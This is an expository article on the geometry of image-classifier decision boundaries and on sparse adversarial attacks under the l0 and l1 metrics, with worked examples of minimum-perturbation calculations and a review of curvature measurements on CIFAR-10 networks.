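# Local linearity of decision boundaries and sparse adversarial attacks under the l0 and l1 metrics

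## What is a decision boundary, and what do l0 and l1 measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only a little, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class but a person would not. Researchers build such inputs mostly to measure how robust a classifier is. To simplify the geometry, many of their algorithms treat the surface that separates two classes as flat near a given input. The property that makes this reasonable is called local linearity. The simplification is especially useful for sparse attacks, which alter only a few of the numbers that make up the input, because a flat surface makes it easy to work out which numbers to alter.

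### Scores, margins and the boundary

Take a colour image of just two pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the whole image is a list of six numbers, or coordinates:

x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1)

Real images are just longer lists of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 coordinates, three per pixel.

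A classifier is a function that takes the list, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the two-pixel image 2.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship", so it predicts "cat". The margin is the score of the current class minus the score of a rival, so it is 0.7 against "dog" and 2.5 against "ship". Usually only the closest rival matters. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels, defines the margin against the highest-scoring rival and counts an attack as successful once that margin drops below zero.

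The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. The margin is zero there, and crossing the boundary changes the predicted class. For the two-pixel image, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,071 dimensions. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per coordinate, that moves x across the boundary when added to x.

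The altered image x + δ must still be a valid image, so every coordinate must stay within its allowed range, here 0 to 1. This requirement is called the box constraint. The first coordinate of x is 0.2, so it can rise by at most 0.8 and fall by at most 0.2.

### Four measures of size

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures it. Consider

δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0)

which turns the first pixel from a strong blue into a middling grey and leaves the second alone. The literature uses four measures:

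| Measure | What it records | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many coordinates change | 2 |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l2 | the ordinary straight-line length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 |

l0 is not a true norm, although papers routinely call it one. A norm must scale with the vector it measures, but doubling every entry of δ doubles its l1, l2 and l-infinity sizes and leaves its l0 size at 2. Under l0, changing a coordinate by 0.001 counts as much as changing it by 0.8.

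The l0 size jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient for an algorithm to follow. The set of perturbations within an l0 budget is also not convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed perturbations can leave the set. For example, suppose one perturbation changes only the first coordinate by 1, and another changes only the second by 1. The perturbation halfway between them changes both coordinates by 0.5, so its l0 size is 2, although each endpoint has an l0 size of 1. The l1 size is 1 at all three points. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the perturbation with the smallest l0 size is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates. A common alternative is to minimise the l1 size and hope that few coordinates change, as Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018)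 do in *SparseFool*.

An l1 budget does not guarantee a sparse attack, because it limits the total change but not how the attack spreads it. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an l1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10. That is enough to push twelve coordinates across their whole range, or to shift all 3,072 coordinates by about 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested how much attacks rely on large changes to a few coordinates by keeping the l1 budget and capping the change to any one coordinate. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median 97% of the original success, and the attacks spread their changes over far more coordinates. A small l1 size is therefore weak evidence of sparsity, and a careful study reports both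 the l0 and l1 sizes.

Papers also differ in what they count under l0. The perturbation δ above changes two coordinates but only one pixel. Cinà, Villani and colleagues let their attack alter each colour channel independently and count the changed channels, out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count changed pixels, out of 1,024, where a pixel has changed if any of its channels has. A budget of 20 pixels therefore allows up to 60 changed coordinates, while a fully used budget of 20 coordinates changes between 7 and 20 pixels. Comparing "l0 = 20" in two papers requires checking which unit each one uses.

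### From a curved surface to a hyperplane

Nobody has a usable formula for the boundary of a large network. What one can compute, given full access to the network (the white-box setting), is the margin at x and its gradient: a list, written w, of how fast the margin changes as each coordinate rises. The first-order Taylor approximation uses these two things to predict the margin nearby:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + w · δ

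Here w · δ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that for the margin between "cat" and "dog" the gradient at the two-pixel image is

w = (−1, 0.2, 1, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5)

so that raising the first pixel's red value lowers the margin, as does lowering its blue value. For the δ above, w · δ = −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7. The margin started at 0.7, so the predicted margin at x + δ is exactly zero, and the approximation places the altered image on the boundary.

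Many other perturbations would do the same. Setting the predicted margin to zero gives the equation w · δ = −0.7, and the points that satisfy it form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line in the plane. The gradient w is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so w is also called the normal vector. Each rival class has its own hyperplane. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, write down all of them and aim at the nearest. When the boundary is a hyperplane, a short calculation gives the smallest perturbation that reaches it, at least for l1, l2 and l-infinity.

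The prediction can be wrong because the gradient changes between x and x + δ. The actual margin at x + δ might be 0.15, for example, in which case the classifier still labels the image a "cat". If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error in the predicted margin is at most λ/2 times the squared l2 length of δ. The possible error therefore grows with the square of the distance, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to it, so the predicted change outweighs the error close to x but may not further out.

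Sparse perturbations tend to move the input further in l2 distance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* applies this bound to a single pixel. Each of the pixel's C channels can change by as much as 1, so the squared length can reach C and the error can reach λC/2. This error is on the scale of the local curvature, and it does not shrink because a full pixel change is never a small step. Changing a colour pixel from black to white moves the input an l2 distance of √3, or about 1.7, which is more than three times the customary l2 budget of 0.5. Changing twenty pixels this way moves it about 7.7.

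The bound is only a guide to what can go wrong, since λ is generally unknown for a real network. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and make the networks' scores piecewise linear. Croce and Hein point out that for these networks the linear approximation is exact within a neighbourhood of the input. It fails only when the perturbation crosses into another piece, where the gradient is different.

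### What attacks look for, and how to score them

Attacks come in two families. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, subject to the box constraint. A fixed-budget attack looks for any class-changing perturbation no larger than a size set in advance, such as 20 pixels. Croce and Hein stress that a minimum-norm attack gives a perturbation size for every image, so a single run shows how the classifier performs at every budget. If the attack needs 3, 8, 15, 22 and 60 pixels on five images, then three of the five fall within a budget of 20 and four within a budget of 30. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget, but it can devote that whole run to the budget of interest.

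Two measures summarise the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose class the attack changes. Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 860 of those. Robust accuracy is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, and the success rate is 860 in 920, or 93.5%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, computes the success rate over all inputs rather than only the correctly classified ones, so the two measures add up to one. The same attack then scores 94%, because the 80 images that the model already got wrong count as successes with a perturbation of size zero. For minimum-norm attacks, papers often give the median perturbation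 size instead, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the inputs.

All of these figures err toward overstating robustness, because a poor attack makes a model look safer than it is. A successful perturbation shows only that the smallest one is no larger, and when a search fails, a better attack may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

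### Why measure sparse robustness at all

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed by an attack so that it resists that attack. At each step, the attack searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, and training then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the perturbed input.

Such training can work well against the kind of change it uses and poorly against others. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, which can alter every coordinate slightly. It classified 92.44% of unaltered test images correctly, and 67.31% under a strong attack of that kind. Zhong and Liu tested a published network of the same design and training method, with a matching 92.4% on unaltered images, and let their attacks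 freely change 20 pixels, less than 2% of the image. Robust accuracy fell to 5.9%, a weakness that a test using only l-infinity changes would have missed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the same pattern for five networks trained against l-infinity changes, which classified between 3.1% and 8.5% of test images correctly when the paper's own attack could change 20 pixels.

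Sparse changes are usually visible, but a person still recognises the picture. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) observes that the altered pixels usually have quite different colours from their neighbours. Zhong and Liu mention physical counterparts, such as broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs, and Modas and colleagues suggest raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign. These examples show that sparse disturbances occur in the world, but not that they are often harmful, because a white-box attack chooses its pixels with full knowledge of the network, while raindrops fall at random. The stronger reason to measure sparse changes is to diagnose the network. Cinà, Villani and colleagues argue that the few coordinates that are enough to change a decision reveal which parts of the input influence it most.

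An attack needs the hyperplane to find those coordinates quickly, but the hyperplane is accurate only near the point where the attack computed it. Modas and colleagues expected their attack to cross the boundary in one step, but it often did not, because boundaries are only "locally flat" and a sparse change can move the image out of the flat neighbourhood. The central question is therefore how far from the input the hyperplane remains accurate.

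## If the boundary were exactly flat, what would the smallest change be?

Suppose for now that the linear prediction is exact, so the boundary is a hyperplane. Let m be the margin at x. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is the smallest δ for which w · δ = −m. The calculations below ignore the slight extra change needed to cross it. Which δ is smallest depends on how size is measured and on whether the coordinates have range limits.

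### The distance to a hyperplane

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about products of vectors, gives the distance almost at once:

|w · δ| ≤ (lq size of w) × (lp size of δ), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. Any δ that reaches the hyperplane has |w · δ| = m, so its lp norm is at least m divided by the lq norm of w. Some δ always attains this bound, so the lp distance to the hyperplane is the margin m divided by the dual norm of w.

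Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, give the smallest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary, a result they credit to Melachrinoudis (1997). Each coordinate moves in the direction that lowers the margin, by an amount proportional to |w_i| raised to the power q − 1. This power is 1 for l2, so coordinates move in proportion to their weights, and 0 for l-infinity, so they all move equally far. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight. With weights of 5, 4 and 3 and p = 1.1, the second coordinate moves only 11% as far as the first, and the third 0.6% as far.

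At p = 1, the smallest change moves only the coordinate with the largest |w_i|, because moving coordinate i by one unit lowers the margin by |w_i|.

The two-pixel image from the previous section had a margin of 0.7 and w = (−1, 0.2, 1, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5). The formula gives:

| Measure | Dual norm of w | Smallest size | A perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 0.70 | (0, 0, −0.7, 0, 0, 0) |
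| l2 | 1.55 | 0.45 | (0.29, −0.06, −0.29, −0.03, 0.09, −0.15) |
| l-infinity | 3.1 | 0.23 | (0.23, −0.23, −0.23, −0.23, 0.23, −0.23) |

The perturbation in the previous section, (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0), also has an l1 size of 0.7. It is another l1 optimum because the first and third weights tie at 1, so the change can be split between them without increasing its l1 size. However, it changes two coordinates when changing one would be enough.

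The smallest l0 change without range limits is always 1, because changing any single coordinate with a nonzero weight by m/|w_i| is enough to reach the hyperplane. Even the fourth coordinate, with a weight of 0.1, would work, but it would have to fall by 7, from 0.4 to −6.6. No image has such a value, so the l0 problem only becomes interesting once the coordinates have limits.

The distance formula also has a rigorous version for curved boundaries. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) replaces the dual norm of w with the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within some distance R of the input. Dividing the margin by that number gives a distance, capped at R, within which the rival class cannot overtake the current one. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its guaranteed distance equals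 the exact distance.

### Adding the range limits

The l2 and l-infinity answers in the table both break the box constraint because they lower the last coordinate from 0.1 to below 0. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the main attacks of the time handled this by clipping, or resetting any out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one. Clipping shrinks the perturbation, which may then no longer reach the hyperplane. Hein and Andriushchenko instead solve for the smallest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane and stays inside the box.

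Let u_i be the furthest that coordinate i can move in the direction that lowers the margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, u_i is x_i if w_i is positive, because the value has to fall, and 1 − x_i if w_i is negative, because the value has to rise. Moving the coordinate in this direction by an amount a_i, between 0 and u_i, lowers the margin by |w_i| × a_i. Moving it the other way raises the margin. The task is to reduce the margin from m to zero with the smallest change.

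Under l1, the size of the change is the sum of the a_i. Minimizing it is a fractional knapsack problem, in which items can be divided and the best strategy is to take those with the highest value per kilogram first. Here, that means changing the coordinates in decreasing order of |w_i|, pushing each to its limit and moving the last one only as far as necessary.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a solution moves coordinate j while coordinate i, which has a larger weight, still has room to move. We can undo a little of the change to j and move i just enough to compensate. Since i has the larger weight, it needs less movement, so the total change falls and the original solution was not optimal.

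Under l0, the size of a change is the number of coordinates it moves. Once a coordinate has moved, it can go to its limit without increasing that number, and there it closes |w_i| × u_i of the margin. Moving coordinates in decreasing order of this product until the margin is closed therefore gives the smallest change. Any k coordinates together close at most the sum of their products, which cannot exceed the sum of the k largest, so if the k largest are not enough, no other k coordinates are.

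The two orders can give very different answers. Suppose three coordinates have weights of 5, 4 and 3 and room of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and the margin is 3. The first coordinate can close at most 0.5 of the margin, the second 1.2 and the third 3.0.

| Method | Change to each coordinate | l0 size | l1 size | Margin closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 without limits | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 3.0, but out of range |
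| The same, clipped | (0.1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| l1 with limits | (0.1, 0.3, 0.433) | 3 | 0.833 | 3.0 |
| l0 with limits | (0, 0, 1.0) | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The l1 order first pushes the two coordinates with larger weights to their limits, but they have little room, so the third must change too. The l0 order starts with the third coordinate, which has the smallest weight but enough room to reach the boundary alone.

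If the attack counts pixels instead of coordinates, the same argument applies to whole pixels. The attack sums the products over each pixel's channels and changes the pixels with the largest sums first. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* uses the same structure for a related task, finding the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. It clips every pixel into range and then keeps the k pixels with the largest gain.

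The smallest change depends on whether we count coordinates or pixels. Suppose the margin is 1, one pixel can close 0.9 of it through a single channel, and another can close 0.4 through each of its three channels. Closing the margin takes at least two coordinates, one in each pixel, but it takes only one pixel if we change all three channels of the second.

### What it costs, and when there is no solution

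Both procedures take time proportional to d log d, because they sort the d coordinates and then make a single pass down the sorted list. Hein and Andriushchenko prove the same O(d log d) bound for l1, l2 and l-infinity. For l2, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight until it hits its limit, and the common factor grows until the perturbation reaches the hyperplane. Sorting gives the order in which the coordinates hit their limits. Croce and Hein note that, except for shallow models, finding the smallest change takes much less computation than running the network.

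Sometimes no point in the box reaches the hyperplane. Together, the coordinates can reduce the margin by at most the sum of |w_i| × u_i, which is 4.7 in the three-coordinate example, so they could not close a margin of 5. Hein and Andriushchenko's procedures detect this case and report that there is no solution. An attack that repeats the calculation many times still needs a next point, so Croce and Hein move every coordinate with a nonzero weight to its limit in the direction that reduces the margin. This gives the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane, where the predicted margin in the example is 0.3. The corner is a poor point for a sparse attack because nearly every coordinate has changed.

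### Why l0 is easy here and NP-hard in general

Sorting solves the l0 problem for one hyperplane, but the problem is NP-hard for a network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove both results for binary inputs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, where the question is whether flipping at most k entries can change the decision. For a single linear unit, they rank the entries by how much each flip helps and flip the top k. This is the order by |w_i| × u_i, where the room u_i is 1 for a flip that helps and 0 for one that does not. For networks with ReLU units, the question is NP-complete, even with only a few layers.

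Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes in a graph that touches every edge. A network with one input per node, all set to 0, and one hidden unit per edge illustrates the connection. Each hidden unit stays active until the input for either end of its edge flips to 1, and the decision changes only when every hidden unit is inactive. The smallest set of flips that changes the decision is therefore a smallest vertex cover. How much a flip helps depends on which inputs have already flipped, because covering an edge twice gains nothing. When the boundary is a hyperplane, each coordinate's contribution is independent of the others, so sorting the coordinates by contribution works.

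The l0 problem can be hard even when the boundaries are flat. Each edge in the graph requires the values at its two ends to add up to at least 1, which is a linear condition. Meeting one such condition with the fewest changes is trivial, but meeting many at once is NP-hard. ReLU networks are linear within each of many regions, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that one can efficiently find the smallest lp perturbation inside a single region. Searching every region and keeping the smallest result would give the exact answer, but there are far too many regions. For l0, even one region can be hard to search, since staying inside it imposes many linear conditions.

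The difficulty also arises under metrics other than l0. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete for l-infinity and for every lp measure with p above 0. These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose these networks without regard to how likely they are in practice.

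In some models, l0 is easier than l1. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that add up many decision stumps, each of which compares one coordinate with a threshold. The coordinates contribute independently to the sum, so sorting them by the largest decrease each can cause solves l0 exactly. Under l1, however, the problem is NP-complete. A stump's output jumps at its threshold, so moving a coordinate halfway there has no effect, and the problem resembles a knapsack problem whose items cannot be divided. Sorting solves l0 whenever the contributions are independent, but for l1 each contribution must also grow in proportion to the change.

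### What the l1 relaxation does and does not guarantee

Modas and colleagues justify minimising l1 instead of l0 by pointing to compressed sensing, the reconstruction of sparse signals from a limited number of linear measurements. There, the solution with the smallest l1 norm is also the sparsest if the measurements meet certain conditions.

For a single hyperplane without range limits, the l1 relaxation also minimizes the number of changed coordinates, because the l1 optimum changes only the coordinate with the largest weight and any perturbation must change at least one. The only exception is a tie for the largest weight, as in the two-pixel image, where an l1 optimum can change more than one coordinate. With range limits, the l1 optimum can change more coordinates than necessary even without a tie. In the three-coordinate example, one change is enough, but the l1 optimum makes three. Adding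 more coordinates with large weights and very little room to change can make this gap arbitrarily large.

The two orders agree when every useful coordinate has the same room, as in an image whose values are all 0 or 1. In ordinary images the room varies, so a value of 0.95 has room of 0.05 if it needs to rise and 0.95 if it needs to fall.

Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is often suboptimal for l0, but suggest that it may be optimal very close to the boundary, where the linear approximation is more accurate. The three-coordinate example shows that an accurate approximation does not guarantee an optimal l0 solution. The approximation there is exact, yet an l1 solver that takes coordinates in order of |w_i|, as SparseFool's does, still changes three coordinates instead of one.

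The l1 optimum gives a lower bound on the number of coordinates that must change. No coordinate can move by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the number of changed coordinates is at least the l1 size of the change. If the smallest change that reaches the hyperplane has an l1 size of 7.2, at least eight coordinates must change.

A better relaxation accounts for how much room each coordinate has to change. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derive the smallest convex set that contains every perturbation within an l0 budget and the range limits. This set is the overlap of the box with a shape like an l1 ball, stretched by different amounts in different directions, which corresponds to dividing each change by the room available in that direction. Minimising this rescaled l1 size on a single hyperplane means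 taking coordinates in order of |w_i| × u_i, the same order as for l0. In the three-coordinate example, only the third coordinate changes.

### Several rival classes

Since each rival class has its own hyperplane, for a linear classifier one can solve the problem separately for each rival and keep the smallest answer. Which rival is nearest depends on the norm. Suppose that a "cat" image has a margin of 2 against both "dog" and "ship":

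| Rival | w | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ship | (3, 3, 3) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

"Dog" is nearest under l1, where the distance depends only on the largest weight. "Ship" is nearest under l2 and l-infinity, where spreading the change over several coordinates makes it smaller. An attack should therefore choose the rival class using the norm it minimises, as Croce and Hein do. SparseFool instead chooses the l2-nearest class and then minimises l1. Here it would choose "ship" and need an l1 change of 0.67, a third more than "dog" requires.

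Range limits can reverse the choice of rival class again. If the first coordinate can move by only 0.1, it can close just 0.4 of the margin against "dog", so that class is out of reach. "Ship" is still 0.67 away if another coordinate can move far enough. Croce and Hein choose the rival by its distance when range limits are ignored and apply the box afterwards, so their attack would start towards "dog" and stop at the corner of the box. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this by solving the box-constrained problem for every rival.

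Checking every rival class takes time when there are many, because each one needs its own gradient. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their attack could use a fixed subset of four hyperplanes. This made the evaluation more than 14 times faster without making it less accurate.

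## How flat are the decision boundaries of real networks?

The previous section assumed that the decision boundary is exactly a hyperplane. Real boundaries curve, so the usefulness of that result depends on how sharply they curve and how far the attack has to move the input. Measurements since 2016, mostly on small image classifiers, suggest that the boundary near an image is nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

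### How to measure the bend

At a point on the boundary, the plane containing the normal vector w and a tangent direction v cuts the surface in a curve. The curvature in direction v is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point. A hyperplane has curvature 0, and a boundary with curvature 4 bends like a circle of radius 0.25. After a step of length t in direction v, a boundary with curvature κ is about κt²/2 away from its tangent hyperplane.

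Computing κ takes the gradient w and the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each coordinate rises. For a direction v of length 1,

κ(v) = −(v · Hv) / (l2 length of w)

The minus sign makes κ positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. Subtracting the two class scores in the other order flips the sign of κ, and papers differ in which order they use.

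Suppose an image has coordinates (a, b, c) = (0.2, 0, 0) and the margin is a − 2b². The boundary is the surface a = 2b², and its nearest point to the image is the origin. There w = (1, 0, 0), and the only nonzero entry of the Hessian is −4, for b, so the curvature is 4 in direction b and 0 in direction c. After a step of 0.1 from the origin in direction b, the boundary is 0.02 from the hyperplane a = 0, on the image's side, while after a step in direction c it still lies on the hyperplane.

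These two values are the principal curvatures. In general, the first principal direction has the greatest curvature, the second has the greatest curvature among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. An input with d coordinates has d − 1 principal curvatures, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071. To find them all, one removes the part of the Hessian along w, divides by the length of w and computes the eigenvalues. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures, which is 2 in the example. Estimating it takes much less computation, because averaging κ(v) over random directions gives the same number, and each direction needs only the product Hv instead of the full Hessian, which has more than nine million entries for CIFAR-10.

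A boundary can have a low mean curvature and still curve strongly in a few directions. If ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 5 and the rest are 0, the mean is 0.016. A sideways step of 0.5 in a typical random direction then shifts the boundary by about 0.002, but the same step in one of the ten curved directions shifts it by about 0.6. The shift in a random direction is small because the curvature κ(v) is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, and a random v gives each of them a weight of about 1/3,071. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel out, so a boundary with ten curvatures of 5, ten of −5 and the rest 0 has a mean of zero without being flat.

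### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images and averaged them across images. The large majority were close to zero. The rest included both signs, with a bias towards negative values, so the boundary near a natural image tends to bend away from it.

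The bias was regular enough to be used to detect adversarial images. An adversarial image sits just across the boundary, and from that side the boundary curves the opposite way. For LeNet, the sign of the mean curvature correctly identified 97% of the original images and 96% of the perturbed ones. (The signs in the paper's table are the opposite of those in its text, possibly because of the order of subtraction.) A detector based on the same idea also worked on three larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the bias is not limited to small networks.

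Fawzi and colleagues also found that different images share many of their curved directions. They combined the most curved directions from 100 training images into 200 shared ones, and found that the boundary was also curved along the leading ones near images they had not used. Although the boundary is curved in few directions, adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately along them. The space spanned by the 200 shared directions contains about 25% of the length of a random perturbation, compared with 64% for adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 60% on NiN.

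A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on most images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used 100 training images to find directions in which LeNet's decision boundary bends towards the image on average. They then drew random perturbations from the space spanned by a few of these directions. These perturbations changed the predicted class of nearly 85% of validation images, although they were only a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the network on most images. Slices of the boundary along universal perturbations showed strong positive curvature, whereas slices along random directions looked very flat.

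Theory had suggested that the decision boundaries of untrained networks could be highly curved. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studied networks with random weights, including weights large enough that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. It traced a flat boundary at the last layer back to the input and found that some of its principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers.

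This result does not contradict the measurements on trained networks. Poole and colleagues plotted only the four largest and four smallest curvatures, so the boundary could still be nearly flat in most other directions. They also present random networks as a baseline for trained ones, and training may change the curvature a great deal.

### Measuring the space around an image

The most detailed measurements come from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class and keeps every coordinate in range. It then searched for the shortest such perturbation perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. The resulting adversarial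 subspace contains the directions in which the boundary is closest, as far as the optimiser could find.

The researchers compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, one trained normally and one with adversarial training. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. According to accuracies in the paper's appendix, a perturbation of l2 length 0.25 along the first direction changed the normally trained network's prediction for 98 of the 100 images, and one along the tenth direction changed it for 89. The adversarially trained network's boundary was much further away. A perturbation of length 1 changed its prediction for only 60 images along the first direction and 19 along the tenth.

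These distances allow a rough test of flatness. If a hyperplane lies at distance r, its distance along any other direction is r divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal. The squared cosines for perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so ten perpendicular directions can all reach a single hyperplane within 0.25 only if r is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.08. In the normally trained network, the first direction reached the boundary within 0.1 for only 46 images, but the tenth reached it within 0.25 for 89. If the optimiser found the nearest points, a single hyperplane cannot describe the boundary within 0.25 of at least 43 images. Possible reasons include curvature and the presence of several rival classes nearby, each with its own boundary.

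Paiton and colleagues measured curvature using 50 of the images and ten adversarial directions for each, although the main text mentions only 50 boundary points. The analysis needs second derivatives, which are zero or undefined everywhere in a ReLU network, so they trained versions with ELU units, which are smoother, and found that this had little effect on accuracy. Strictly speaking, their curvature values describe the ELU networks.

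Mean curvature was higher at boundary points that separate an image from its adversarial version than at those that separate two natural test images, so measuring between two natural images would underestimate the curvature where attacks cross the boundary. At points of the same kind, curvature was notably larger within the adversarial subspace than within a random one. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

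The normally trained network's decision boundary was again biased towards negative mean curvature near images. Part of this bias may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest each image. Negative curvature there can have any radius, but the paper notes that positive curvature must have a radius greater than the distance to the image, because otherwise another boundary point would be nearer.

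Adversarial training made the boundary flatter between natural images and near adversarial points, with a larger effect close to images. The two networks differed less in random subspaces, so a study of random directions alone would have missed much of the flattening. The results were largely the same for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for a larger network, although the check on the larger network covered only ten images. The training method affected curvature and distance much more than the architecture did. Some defences aim to flatten the boundary directly by penalising curvature during training.

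### Did earlier studies get the curvature wrong?

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. They tested these formulas and their own on spheres, where every principal curvature is known to be 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150, the formula of Poole and colleagues had an error of 0.1, and the formula of Paiton and colleagues was exact up to rounding.

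The thesis formula removes the part of the Hessian along the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length 1, which can distort the result badly. The formula of Poole and colleagues does scale the gradient, but it returns ten eigenvalues for a surface that has only nine principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue, along the normal, is zero. If the other nine are exact, this zero alone produces an average error of exactly 0.1. The same explanation fits all nine spheres in the test, so the formula's principal curvatures appear to be correct.

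The 2017 measurements are harder to judge. Fawzi and colleagues print the formula without the scaling, but their code may have included it, and Paiton and colleagues accept that earlier work may have computed the right values for its own setting. The exact sizes of the 2017 curvatures are therefore somewhat uncertain. The negative bias is better supported, since it also appears in the 2026 measurements, which use a different formula.

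### How flat is flat enough?

The effect of a boundary's curvature on an attack depends on how far the attack travels. A curvature of 2 is negligible over a distance of 0.01 but serious over a distance of 1. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) formalized this in a theorem about attacks restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space.

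The projection of the boundary's normal vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space has only about √(m/d) of the vector's length. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, the smallest class-changing perturbation within the subspace is therefore about r√(d/m) long. When m is one hundredth of d, this is ten times r. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature κ deviates from the hyperplane by about κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only when κr is small compared with m/d.

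The theorem shows that if κr is at most about 0.2 × m/d, then with high probability the smallest perturbation in the subspace is between 0.875 and 1.45 times the flat prediction, up to factors that approach 1 as m grows. If the subspace has one hundredth of the input dimensions, the theorem requires κr to be at most 0.002, so the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to it. Here κ is the curvature at the worst point of the whole boundary between two classes, defined by the largest balls that fit against it on either side. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary for any one image.

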